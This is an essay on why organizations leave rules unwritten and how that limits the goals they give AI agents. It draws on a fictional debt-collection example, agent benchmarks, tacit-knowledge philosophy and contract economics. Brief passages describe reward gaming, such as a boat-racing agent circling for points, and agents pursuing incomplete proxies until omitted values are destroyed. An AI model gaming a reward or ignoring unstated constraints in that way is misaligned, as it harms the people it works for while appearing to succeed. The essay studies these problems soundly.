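# Tacit organizational rules as a limit on specifying goals to AI agents

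## What is an unstated rule, and why does an agent's goal depend on it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a database or email. People who give an agent a task describe the result they want, but they also expect it to follow rules they leave out. An *unstated rule* is one that a person or organization expects the agent to follow but that nobody has told it, whatever the reason. The problem is older than AI. Software engineers face it when they collect requirements from a customer, and economists study a related problem called incomplete contracts. Agents make it more pressing because they can act on several hundred cases before anyone who knows the missing rule looks at one.

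### The supplier's 400 letters

The following example is fictional. A supplier of kitchen equipment uses an agent to look after unpaid bills. One Monday the office manager types an instruction: send a final notice to every customer whose invoice is more than 60 days late. A final notice threatens to stop deliveries and to pass the debt to a collector. The ledger lists 400 such accounts. Staff doing the job by hand would send 388 letters, because they would never send one to these 12 customers:

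| Customer | Why staff would send no final notice | Where the reason lies |
|---|---|---|
| A café | It will pay within days, and a threat would lose it | The credit controller can tell, but cannot say how |
| The oldest customer | The owner always phones him herself | Everyone in the office knows |
| A baker | He died last week | His daughter's email in the accounts inbox |
| The supplier's own second branch | The firm would be threatening itself | Everyone knows; the address also gives it away |
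| A school canteen | The old billing program skipped its customer code; nobody remembers why | The program's code |
| A hotel that owes 40 cents | The old program skipped very small balances | The program's settings |
| A restaurant group | A handshake deal lets it pay quarterly | Half with a salesman, half with the bookkeeper |
| A caterer | Lawyers are handling a dispute over a faulty oven | The lawyers and the finance director, in confidence |
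| A bar | A salesman gave it extra time without authority | The salesman, who has told nobody |
| A hospital | It has returned goods and is waiting for a credit | An old procedure on the shared drive |
| A bistro | It is paying in installments | A signed agreement in the contracts folder |
| A pub | It is insolvent, and demands must go to the administrator | A mark in the customer database |

Whoever supplies the agent's goal is its *principal*, the person or organization the agent acts for. The office manager gives the instruction, but she cannot lift the lawyers' hold on the caterer's account. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated office tasks designed around this gap in authority. The user who hands over the work cannot waive an approver's signature or a customer's refusal of consent. AI developers use the word "principal" in a related but wider way. *Claude's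 Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the company Anthropic says its Claude models should behave, lists Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users as principals.

The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and keeps it running. In Lee and colleagues' tasks, the harness can send the model back to work up to six times if it stops before finishing. At the supplier, the harness determines whether the agent can open the accounts inbox and whether anyone receives its questions.

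A task's *specification* is everything the agent is told, by anyone, about the goal, context and constraints. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on incomplete instructions, writes the intended specification as σ\* = (g\*, c\*, k\*). The *goal* g\* is the final state and the deliverables, here the notices sent. The *context* c\* is the information needed to produce them, such as the right ledger and the customers' addresses. The *constraints* k\* cover permitted actions, approvals and things to preserve, including the lawyers' hold. If σ is the specification the agent receives, the unstated rules are among the parts of σ\* missing from σ.

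Several of the twelve rules determine what the words of the goal mean, as well as restricting how the agent may reach it. The restaurant group pays quarterly by agreement, so its invoice is not late. The second branch is a customer only for bookkeeping. Staff apply such rules when they read the office manager's sentence and take it to refer to 388 accounts, while the agent reads it without them and gets 400.

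Whether the agent did well then depends on whether one scores *completion* (finishing the task) or *compliance* (keeping the constraints). An agent that posts all 400 letters looks finished but has broken the lawyers' hold, while one that stops to ask about the caterer has kept the hold but left work undone. Huang and colleagues scored the two separately over 20,160 runs, with 48 tasks, five models and four harnesses. Blurring or removing the goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Blurring or removing the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. So a gap in the goal tends to hold up the work, which somebody will notice, while a gap in the constraints usually doesn't hold it up. The scoring also counted breaches of restrictions that the researchers had removed from the instructions, so the 73-point fall doesn't measure carelessness.

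### Why rules go unstated

Requirements engineers, who work out what a customer needs before the software is built, define tacit knowledge very broadly. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) defines it as what a customer knows but does not pass to the analyst, for any reason. That would cover most of the table, but different reasons call for different remedies, so it helps to reserve the term *tacit rule* for an unstated rule that those who follow it do not notice or cannot readily put into words. *Unknown knowns* (2011), the abstract of a conference panel on requirements, distinguishes people who withhold knowledge for advantage, people who do not see its value, people who try to express it and fail, and people who do not realize they have it. Organizations add further cases, because some of their rules are in software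 or files, and others are not known by any single person.

The café is the hardest of the twelve, because the credit controller has a skill that can't be put into a sentence. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes physicists with a similar difficulty. For about 20 years a Moscow laboratory had reported that sapphire crystals, when struck, ring with a quality factor (a measure of how slowly the ringing dies away) of up to 400 million. No Western laboratory got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999, after a Glasgow team had spent a week in Moscow and a Moscow physicist had made two week-long visits to Glasgow. Collins, a sociologist who takes the idea of tacit knowledge from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, distinguishes things that people can convey only by pointing or demonstrating from abilities, like speaking one's native language, that people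 learn only through apprenticeship and imitation. To uncover the credit controller's rule, somebody would have to work beside her or study her past decisions. Even then, they might end up with a good copy of her verdicts that contains no rule anyone could check.

Staff could easily explain the owner's phone calls, the baker's death or the second branch, but they take them for granted. This is normally efficient. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues observe in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that people don't have to make everything explicit, provided they share an understanding of what they leave out. A newcomer lacks that understanding, which leads to what Collins calls "mismatched salience": one side does not realize that the other needs telling, and the other does not know what to ask. *Elicitation*, the work of getting people to state needs and rules they have not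 stated, has to get around this. The bookkeeper may have no answer when asked for "any exceptions", but would strike the second branch off a draft list at once.

People have forgotten the rule about the school canteen, but the old program kept applying it. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a case study, describes an agent that rewrote old software and kept the rules that were written as explicit checks in the code. It missed an optional parameter that dropped one category, energy, from the results. It also missed a block on deleting certain codes, some of which the program loaded from a database at startup, and two filters that admitted only records with an identifier above zero. An agent could easily miss the hotel's 40 cents in the same way. The study recommends that developers state such restrictions clearly themselves, but they can do this only if they remember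 them. Otherwise, someone has to read the old code together with its settings, or run the old program alongside the agent and compare the two lists of letters. Either method would uncover the rule but not the reason for it, so the supplier still would not know whether the canteen should be exempt.

The salesman knows that the quarterly deal exists, and the bookkeeper knows which of the group's accounts it covers, so either of them alone would give the agent only half the rule. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, a conceptual proposal, that an AI system typically receives the procedure, while the organization also works by exceptions, judgments and lessons from past failures. They single out cases where people know that a factor matters but don't know its value in the case at hand. Here the factor is the payment terms, and the agent would have to combine both employees'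 answers to find each account's terms.

People hide the reasons for the bar and the caterer on purpose. The salesman is protecting himself and will evade further questions, but a promise not to penalize him for telling the truth might work. Li and Zhao warn that the opposite policy, keeping lasting records of who failed and how, can make employees less candid. That is a risk for any program of *externalization*, the turning of tacit knowledge into statements that others can read and use. For the caterer, the lawyers need only put a do-not-contact mark on the account and can keep the dispute to themselves, because an agent can follow a rule without knowing the reason for it.

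That leaves the hospital, the bistro and the pub, whose rules are already on file in places nobody pointed the agent to. These rules are the easiest to find, because the agent can search for them or the user can name the right document, though the agent may have to combine sources. In one task from Lee and colleagues, a finance procedure requires two signatures before a payment, and only the payment tool shows that one is missing. Other tasks involve mailboxes under a litigation hold (a legal duty to keep records) and contacts who have opted out of messages. The instructions for these tasks name the document that contains the rule, so the rule is a borderline case of an unstated one. The supplier's office manager named no document, so her agent would first have to think to look for one.

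### General norms and local rules

A *general norm* is an expectation that people share widely enough for a model to have learned it in training, such as not deleting the only copy of a file or not threatening a family in the week of a death. A *local rule* is specific to one organization, team or system, and nobody can know it without access to that place. The two can combine, as in the case of the baker's family. Any current model has the norm that protects them, but the fact that makes it apply is in a single email.

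Greater capability should help more with general norms than with private arrangements like the handshake deal. General norms run through the text on which developers train models, so a better model can learn them more fully and recognize more of the situations they cover. The handshake deal left no trace in that text. Imagine two suppliers with identical instructions, ledgers, mail and staff answers, only one of which has made such a deal. Everything the agent can read, observe or ask is the same at both firms, so it has no basis for treating them differently, however capable it is. Whether it sends the letter at both firms or at neither, it will be wrong at one of them. A more capable agent can search better and infer more from what it finds, but it cannot find information that isn't there. It may still know that firms of this size usually have a few private arrangements, and hold back for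 that reason, without knowing whose they are.

Measurements provide only loose evidence on this. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements, mostly general norms. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space expects it to keep files that have no backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. GPT-5 scored 44.9%, ahead of its successors GPT-5.1 (20.5%) and GPT-5.2 (33.7%), so a newer model was not always better even at norms it could have learned. But the test included only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, which lowers the scores, and newer models have since outscored all of these. The scores also don't separate general norms from local rules, so the case for a difference between them rests on the argument about access.

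Developers' guidance relies heavily on the agent's judgment. Askell and Carlsmith favor judgment over strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, asks for judgment where instructions do not address the case, within the bounds of human intent and oversight. Judgment is enough for the baker once the agent has read the email, but the agent cannot use it to discover the handshake. Askell and Carlsmith partly allow for this gap, since they expect Anthropic's more specific guidelines to supply context that Claude lacks by default. Employers need a similar way to give an agent their local rules.

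### What the agent could find out

A *discoverable rule* is an unstated rule that the agent could find or infer from what it is able to read, observe or ask. A local rule can be discoverable, depending on the agent's permissions. With only the ledger, the supplier's agent might question the hotel's 40 cents but little else. With access to the inbox, the shared drive, the customer database and the old program, it could discover seven of the twelve rules. If it could also question the accounts and sales staff, it could learn of the owner's phone calls and the quarterly deal. It could even learn how to treat the café, since the credit controller can rule on one named account without being able to state her rule. The rules for the caterer and the bar would still be undiscoverable.

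Test designers usually make sure in advance that an agent can discover the unstated requirements. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had reviewers confirm this for each requirement, and gave the agent no way to ask the user. An agent in an office has no such assurance, so if it finds ten exceptions when there are twelve, it has no record showing that two are missing.

Discovering an unstated rule is therefore a separate problem from noticing that context is missing. The bar's account looks like any other late account, so nothing about it would prompt the agent to ask. When the agent has neither found the rule nor noticed the gap, it still has to act in a way the supplier could accept afterwards. It might send the letters in small batches, so that an angry call from the bar reaches the office before the rest go out.

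## Why do organizations not write all their rules down?

The supplier's agent would have sent the right 388 letters if somebody had given it a list of the twelve exceptions. No such list exists, partly because writing takes time, rules change, and people have motives for keeping quiet. Philosophers and sociologists have also made the stronger claim that people cannot put some of what they know into words at all. The difference matters in practice because paying staff to write more helps only with rules they are able to describe.

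### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi, from whom Collins took the idea of tacit knowledge, started from physical skills. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) points out that a man can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing focal awareness, such as a batsman's awareness of the ball he attends to, from subsidiary awareness, such as his feel of the bat he relies on. He holds that nobody can have both kinds toward the same thing at once: "if you look at your bat instead, you lose the stroke". People can describe what they attend to, but they often cannot say what they merely rely on, because they know it only through the result.

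Judgment works the same way, according to Polanyi. People recognize a face without being able to list the features they recognize it by. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. In much the same way, the supplier's credit controller can probably recognize a café that will pay without being able to list the signs.

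Polanyi also drew on experiments, including one in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right moments, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. This supports the claim that people can act on a pattern they cannot state. The claim has limits, though, because people could readily observe the signals once somebody had identified them, and in a related experiment some subjects then avoided the shocks on purpose. So an observer may be able to state a rule that its followers cannot, and in one experiment a language model described experts' practice better than the experts did.

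Polanyi's argument about teaching is harder to answer. An instructor can break a skill into steps, but the pupil still has to work out how to perform and combine them. To that extent the instructor has not defined what the pupil must do, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the instructor could not tell him.

### The regress of rules

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar argument against the view that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* explains that following a recipe or a map is itself something people do well or badly and learn by practice. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of instructions that involve a screwdriver. The reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If that knowledge were another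 set of instructions, the reader would need more instructions to apply those, and so on without end.

Collins makes the same point about rules in general. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes his statement that "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application" and his example of someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 "in the same way". That person will normally write 10, 12, 14, 16. An instruction to keep adding 2 does not rule out 82, 822, 8222, because writing a 2 on the end also adds a 2 in some sense. In a cheering crowd, the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?" Collins concludes that people know how to go on because they share a way of life.

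An office has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the supplier's manager writes, "Send no final notice on a disputed invoice." The caterer's quarrel over a faulty oven is plainly a dispute, but it is less clear whether a customer who grumbled about the price on the telephone has disputed the invoice. If she defines a dispute as a written complaint, somebody still has to decide whether a sarcastic email is a complaint. She can stop defining terms only when her reader knows enough about how the office works to decide the remaining cases as the staff would.

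Philosophers disagree about what the regress proves. One version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, assumes that people must contemplate a proposition before they can use it. Rejecting that assumption stops the regress at the first step. Thornton, drawing on Wittgenstein, objects that the possibility of doubting what a rule means does not show that anybody actually doubts it. Regular drivers, for example, have no doubt about what a stop sign means.

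That objection seems right, and it makes the regress less worrying for people who write instructions for agents. A written rule only has to settle the questions its actual reader would get wrong. A current language model will continue 2, 4, 6, 8 as most people do, and it mostly uses the word "dispute" in the ordinary ways. But it can't determine from its training whether this supplier's accounts staff count a grumble on the telephone as a dispute.

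### What could be written down in principle

Collins's study of the sapphire measurements sorted unwritten knowledge into five groups. He later settled on three, based on what makes the knowledge hard to explain. The table follows his *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, with the supplier's deal added as an example.

| Kind | Why it is unwritten | Example | Could somebody write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
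| Relational | People keep it secret, or it does not occur to them to mention it | The restaurant group's handshake deal | Yes, at least a bit at a time |
| Somatic | It depends on how human bodies and brains work | Balancing on a bicycle | In principle, through scientific study |
| Collective | It belongs to a society and its way of life | Judging whether a baker's loaf is acceptable | Not "as far as we can foresee" |

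The bicycle shows why somatic knowledge is less mysterious than it looks. Polanyi himself supplied a formula for staying upright. A rider who is tilting at an angle α at speed v should steer into a curve on that side whose radius r satisfies

r ∝ v²/α.

No human can ride a bicycle by calculating from a written rule, but Collins, in an article that Thornton quotes, suggests that a robot with faster reactions might. Thornton objects that we would learn about the task of cycling from the robot's success, but nothing about what the human cyclist knows. For someone who wants to delegate the task, though, the robot's success is what matters, so a written rule may be useful to a machine even if it is useless to people who have the skill.

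Collins considers collective knowledge the hardest of the three kinds to explain, though all three usually occur together. Much of a master baker's work can be mechanized, for example, but a machine has no standard of its own for how flawed a loaf can be before customers object. Collins accepts that someone may one day explain social knowledge scientifically, and claims only that small steps from present understanding will not produce that explanation.

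Language models now write fluently in languages that, on Collins's account, people can learn only from other speakers, although nobody wrote out all the rules of usage for the models. Knowledge that people cannot write down can therefore still reach a machine if enough of its effects are in text. That condition holds for English, but it may well fail for an accounts office of six people who settle most things by talking. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), a proposal for letting employees' AI assistants exchange what they have recorded, goes further and claims that such records cannot capture somatic or collective knowledge. Its prototype shows only that the system can be built and does not test that limit.

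### Can an organization convert tacit knowledge?

Management researchers have often been more optimistic. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi described organizations as converting knowledge back and forth between tacit and explicit forms. Their model, SECI, is named after the four steps of a repeating cycle. In *socialization*, an apprentice picks up a master's tacit knowledge by watching, imitating and practicing. In *externalization*, people put tacit knowledge into words, models or metaphors. In *combination*, they join pieces of explicit knowledge, and in *internalization*, they absorb explicit knowledge until they can use it without thinking about it.

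Nonaka and Takeuchi's best-known case is a bread machine that the Japanese company Matsushita launched in 1987. *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) reproduces their account. An early prototype made poor bread, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. She described his kneading as a "twisting stretch" and told the engineers to make the machine's propeller move faster or more strongly. The engineers also added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back so that it would stretch. After a year of trial and error, the team had specifications that reproduced the baker's technique. Nonaka and Takeuchi count both the phrase and the ribs as tacit knowledge made explicit.

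Tsoukas thinks Nonaka and Takeuchi misread Polanyi. While Tanaka kneaded, she relied on the feel of her hands to attend to the dough. Describing her hands was a different activity, and she could report only the part of the skill that fits into statements. In Tsoukas's view, her phrase for the kneading drew the engineers' attention to a feature they had overlooked, but it did not give them her skill. Nonaka and Takeuchi's account supports this, since the engineers could not make sense of the kneading until they had gone to the hotel and handled dough themselves. Gourlay, another critic of Nonaka and Takeuchi's model, objects that it leaves out inherently tacit knowledge, which no process could convert into explicit knowledge.

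Still, the machine made good bread, because the engineers needed only enough of the baker's skill to make it knead properly. Tsoukas's argument provides no way to measure what Tanaka left unsaid, or to tell whether a given job requires it. A firm that writes rules for an agent is in a similar position to Matsushita. Its written rules won't fully replace what the staff know, and the firm can find out whether the rules are good enough only by trying them on real cases, as the engineers did for a year.

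### Work as described and work as done

Anthropologists found the gap between instructions and practice by watching people work, often with photocopiers. Duguid (2013) recalls in *On rereading* that Lucy Suchman did her doctoral research at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. She filmed pairs of people using a copier for the first time with help from a computerized system. The system displayed instructions based on its model of what the users were trying to do, but it could register only actions that changed the state of the machine, such as pressing a button. It could not detect their conversation or puzzled looks, so it could keep displaying instructions for a plan they were not following.

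Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, calls it an "intractable problem" to settle in advance what instructions will mean in every situation where somebody has to apply them. She argues that people use plans as a resource while they respond to the situation in front of them, contrary to the view then common in cognitive science that a plan prescribes action down to any level of detail.

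Julian Orr studied the technicians who repaired Xerox's copiers at customers' offices. The company gave them documentation that led them step by step through diagnosis and repair. Orr found that they improvised when they met difficult faults, and that they told each other stories that preserved cases the documentation left out. Li and Zhao, summarizing his study, call these "war stories". Unlike knowing how to ride a bicycle, this was knowledge that the technicians regularly put into words for one another, but it did not reach the manual.

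*Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (Brown and Duguid, 1991) draws on Orr's work to argue that the way people work "usually" differs fundamentally from the way manuals, training programs, organizational charts and job descriptions present it, and that organizations still rely on those descriptions when they try to improve the work. The article has been very influential, but it reinterprets Orr's fieldwork and adds none of its own on the same scale. Suchman's evidence also comes from Xerox. Copiers break down in ways their designers did not foresee, so repairing them probably takes more improvisation than running a payroll does. These studies therefore can't show that the difference is usual across organizations, although few people who have worked in an office will find that implausible.

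Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland later named two sides of a routine. The *ostensive* side is the routine as people describe it in the abstract, and the *performative* side is what particular people do on particular occasions. At the supplier, the ostensive routine might be to remind, then warn, then threaten. The performance on a given Monday might include skipping a customer whose kitchen has flooded. Li and Zhao use this distinction to warn against mistaking the description of a routine for the work itself. The distinction also suggests why a manager who asks staff how they collect debts will hear about the three steps but not about skipping the customer with the flooded kitchen.

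### Working to rule

Employees sometimes exploit the gap between the written rules and how work is actually done. In a work-to-rule, staff in a dispute with their employer do only what the written rules require. Railway workers may carry out every check in the rule book at full length, and clerks may send back every form that contains a trivial error. Work slows down, sometimes until the service breaks down. Following the rules should not cause this harm if they fully described how the organization runs.

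In 1972 the English Court of Appeal held that railway staff who worked strictly to the rule book were breaking their contracts, because employees may not use the rule book to wreck the service. The judges were in effect enforcing an unwritten rule about how to interpret the rule book.

Missing knowledge, however, is only one cause of the slowdown when staff work to rule. Staff also withdraw goodwill, such as unpaid overtime, and choose the slower reading of a rule that allows two. Some rules were too strict from the start, and the service ran on time only because people ignored them. An AI agent that obeyed such a rule would be working to rule, though not as a protest. The tactic depends on staff knowing which helpful things to stop doing, so they could probably write many of them down if they wanted to.

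### Cost, change, deniability and power

According to the research that Sundaresan reviews, most of the knowledge that employees fail to share stays unshared because they do not know who would benefit from it, nobody prompts them to share it, or they are too busy. Directories of who knows what tend to fail because people stop updating them as their workload grows. Teams that work apart also invent different names for the same thing, so a search can miss a rule that somebody wrote down.

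Leaving rules unwritten is often sensible. Roughly, a rule is worth writing down when

n × p × L > c + m,

where n is the number of times the case will come up before the rule changes, p is the chance that the person handling it would get it wrong unaided, L is the loss from each mistake, c is the cost of writing the rule and m is the cost of keeping it up to date. Everybody at the supplier knows about the second branch, so p is close to zero and a written rule would be a waste of time. An agent that starts each run with only what the firm gives it is like a new employee every Monday, and for a local rule of this kind p may be close to one. So the same rule can become worth writing on the day the firm hands over the job, even though nothing about the rule has changed.

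Rapid change, however, makes a rule less worth writing down, because it lowers n and raises m. If the supplier allows cafés an extra month to pay during a wet summer, the concession may end before anybody records it. If somebody records it but forgets to delete the entry, the agent may still be granting the extra month at Christmas.

Other rules stay unwritten because somebody benefits from keeping them that way. A finance director who doesn't want staff to chase the largest customer for payment, however much it owes, may prefer to tell them in person, so that there is no record for an auditor or a court to find. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that such secrets deserve more attention than Collins gives them, because they show how unclear the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge is. Everyone involved may understand the director's rule and still be able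 to deny that it exists. Denial becomes harder when the work is delegated to an AI agent, because instructions to an agent are normally recorded in writing. The director then has to either put the rule in writing or let the agent threaten the customer over its debts.

Knowledge can also protect a job. A bookkeeper who alone understands the restaurant group's accounts knows she is difficult to replace. Sundaresan cites studies that found that many employees deliberately hide knowledge from colleagues, and that traced this to competition, hostile treatment and a feeling of owning what one knows. Some employees now withhold knowledge from AI systems as well. Closer monitoring does not reliably solve the problem. In one study Sundaresan cites, close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing among military officers. In another, monitoring meant to develop employees was associated with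 more sharing, while monitoring meant to deter them made no significant difference.

### How much of the gap is a limit in principle?

People probably leave most individual rules unwritten because writing them down takes time or could hurt the writer. In the supplier example, somebody with the time and nothing to lose could write a sentence that would stop the letter for eleven of the twelve customers. The example is invented, so the count proves nothing, but Orr's technicians also support this explanation, because they could tell each other what the manual lacked. None of these studies counted how many of a real organization's unwritten rules could be put into words.

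The café is the exception, but even there the credit controller can use what she knows to restrain the agent, as long as she still works at the supplier and somebody shows her the list.

A more serious limit is that an organization cannot write down all its rules, even if somebody could write down any one of them, because part of what its staff would do has never taken the form of a rule. Before the baker died, nobody at the supplier may ever have considered what to do about the debts of a customer who had just died, but the staff would have known when they read his daughter's email. A bereavement policy would cover the next such case but not the customer whose kitchen floods, and the firm cannot list in advance every situation in which its staff would decide that they shouldn't send a final notice.

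## What goes wrong when an agent pursues a goal with rules missing?

Firms have always given people incomplete instructions, usually without serious harm. Economists and lawyers study this problem through *incomplete contracts*, agreements that do not settle what each side must do in every situation. They have explained why gaps are unavoidable and what normally keeps them harmless. AI researchers have borrowed the idea because an AI agent may receive instructions with the same gaps but lack the same protection.

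### Why contracts have gaps

A contract can look complete when it isn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. The parties may not have thought of hurricanes, or may have decided that the clause wasn't worth a lawyer's time. They may leave out a term because no court could check whether they had kept it. Sometimes they plan to renegotiate once they know more, and sometimes one side keeps quiet about a risk because mentioning it would weaken its bargaining position.

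In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash proves to be the impurity that matters. The contract does not mention ash, so the mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. Hart and Sanford Grossman concluded in the 1980s that the critical question about any incomplete contract is who has the right to decide what it leaves open. They called this right the residual control right and identified it with ownership. If the plant buys the mine, it can order low-ash coal.

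Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole doubted that such gaps had to matter. They showed that two parties could, in theory, write a contract that gets them to reveal facts no court can verify. For example, the mine announces its costs, the plant may challenge the figure, and fines make it unprofitable to lie or to challenge an honest figure. Hart replies that he knows of no business that uses such a scheme, and concludes that people are not fully rational. A more basic obstacle in delegated work is that the scheme requires both parties to know the fact in question, and the supplier's agent doesn't know that the restaurant group has a handshake deal.

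### What fills the gaps

Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin, for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*. He found that many companies planned little for what might go wrong in their deals. Buyers and sellers exchanged printed forms with conflicting small print, which neither side read. One packaging manufacturer audited its orders for a few days in each of four years. In 59.5% to 75% of those orders, the two sides had not agreed on terms or had not formed a contract at all.

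Custom sometimes overrode the law. A buyer who canceled an order legally owed the seller its lost profit, but all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. An AI agent working for a seller that knew the law and the order form but not this custom would have billed customers who canceled for the lost profit, and the seller would probably have lost those customers.

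Macaulay attributes the success of these loose arrangements partly to shared trade customs, which filled gaps in what the parties had written. People also had reasons to behave well. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, sellers wanted repeat orders, and a bad reputation spread through trade associations and country clubs. Macaulay called the study preliminary and warned that its sample might be biased. According to Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, he later answered a critic of his methods by citing many researchers who had similar findings in very different places.

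The parties to a contract don't always share an understanding about what it leaves out. In one of Macaulay's examples, a seller of taxicabs assumes that he need only repair a faulty cab, while the buyer assumes that the seller must also make up the fares lost in the meantime. Or neither may have thought about the lost fares. The contract reads the same in all these cases, so an agent whose instructions don't mention an issue can't tell whether there is an unwritten rule to look for.

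### Rewarding what can be measured

Some of what an employer wants is hard to measure, even if everybody could name it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the paper's model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the incentive on the measurable task should be, and the best contract may be a fixed wage.

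If the supplier paid its credit controller a commission on the cash she collected, she would threaten more customers and spend less time keeping them happy. She has little reason to do this on a fixed salary. An agent told to collect as much cash as possible this month is in roughly the same position as a controller on commission.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can restrict what a worker may do instead of rewarding what she should do. Firms use such restrictions extensively where performance is hard to assess. A supplier that can't measure goodwill can still forbid the controller to threaten anyone who has been a customer for more than ten years.

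### The reward function as a contract

Developers train some AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a *reward function* scores the system's actions and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is an incomplete contract, for much the same reasons that written contracts are incomplete. Designers can't foresee every situation, have limited time for those they do foresee, and don't know how to express some of what they want as a reward. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and want designers to look for the best incomplete reward function they can write.

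Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone leaves a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward includes nothing about vases. A human mover whose contract paid only per box would walk around the vase. She would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, and she would assume her contract covered such things. Law and custom add *implied terms* to her contract, and she knows how to work out what they are, whereas the robot has only the reward to guide it.

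*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to language models and treats a user's prompt as an implicit offer of a contract. A language-model agent at work is therefore subject to both the reward its developer used in training and the specification its principal wrote, and both are incomplete. The supplier's office manager controls the specification but not the reward, so she can correct a gap in the reward only by adding instructions.

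### What happens when a goal omits something of value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out mathematically what happens when an agent pursues an incomplete goal as far as it can. They describe the world by L quantities that the principal values, such as cash and goodwill. The true value U is continuous and rises with each quantity. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one quantity means less of another. Each quantity also has a minimum. The agent receives a *proxy*, a substitute goal that rises with some of the quantities and ignores the rest. It keeps increasing the proxy toward the highest level that resources allow.

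Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every quantity omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

The second result is about how bad the outcome can get. It requires that, for every level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. Then pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually drives true value down to u or lower, however low u is, if an omitted quantity has a low enough minimum. The condition is also necessary, because without it the agent can pursue some incomplete proxy without this happening.

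In a small example, the supplier has ten units of effort to split between cash collected, x, and customer goodwill, y. The true value of the result is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The office starts at (4, 6), then an agent takes over with instructions to increase x.

| Cash x | Goodwill y | True value √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
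| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving a little effort from goodwill to cash adds value at the rate 1/(2√x) and removes it at the rate 1/(2√y), so the change raises true value only while x is smaller than y. True value rises by half a percent, returns to its starting level at (6, 4), and ends up 29% below it, at 3.16. Goodwill finishes at its floor, as the first result requires, and true value stops falling only because that floor is zero here. The loss could be unlimited only if goodwill could turn negative, as when angry customers warn others away, and each further step did more damage. If true value were x + y, the agent could move all the effort to cash without losing anything.

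Early improvement therefore doesn't show that the goal was complete. A manager who tried the agent until it reached (5, 5) would see more cash and, if she could measure it, more true value, because the office had previously put too little effort into collecting. Cash keeps rising steadily after that point, so the cash figures don't show that things are getting worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated content recommendation system whose designers valued ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four they put into the proxy, the system eventually left them worse off than at the start.

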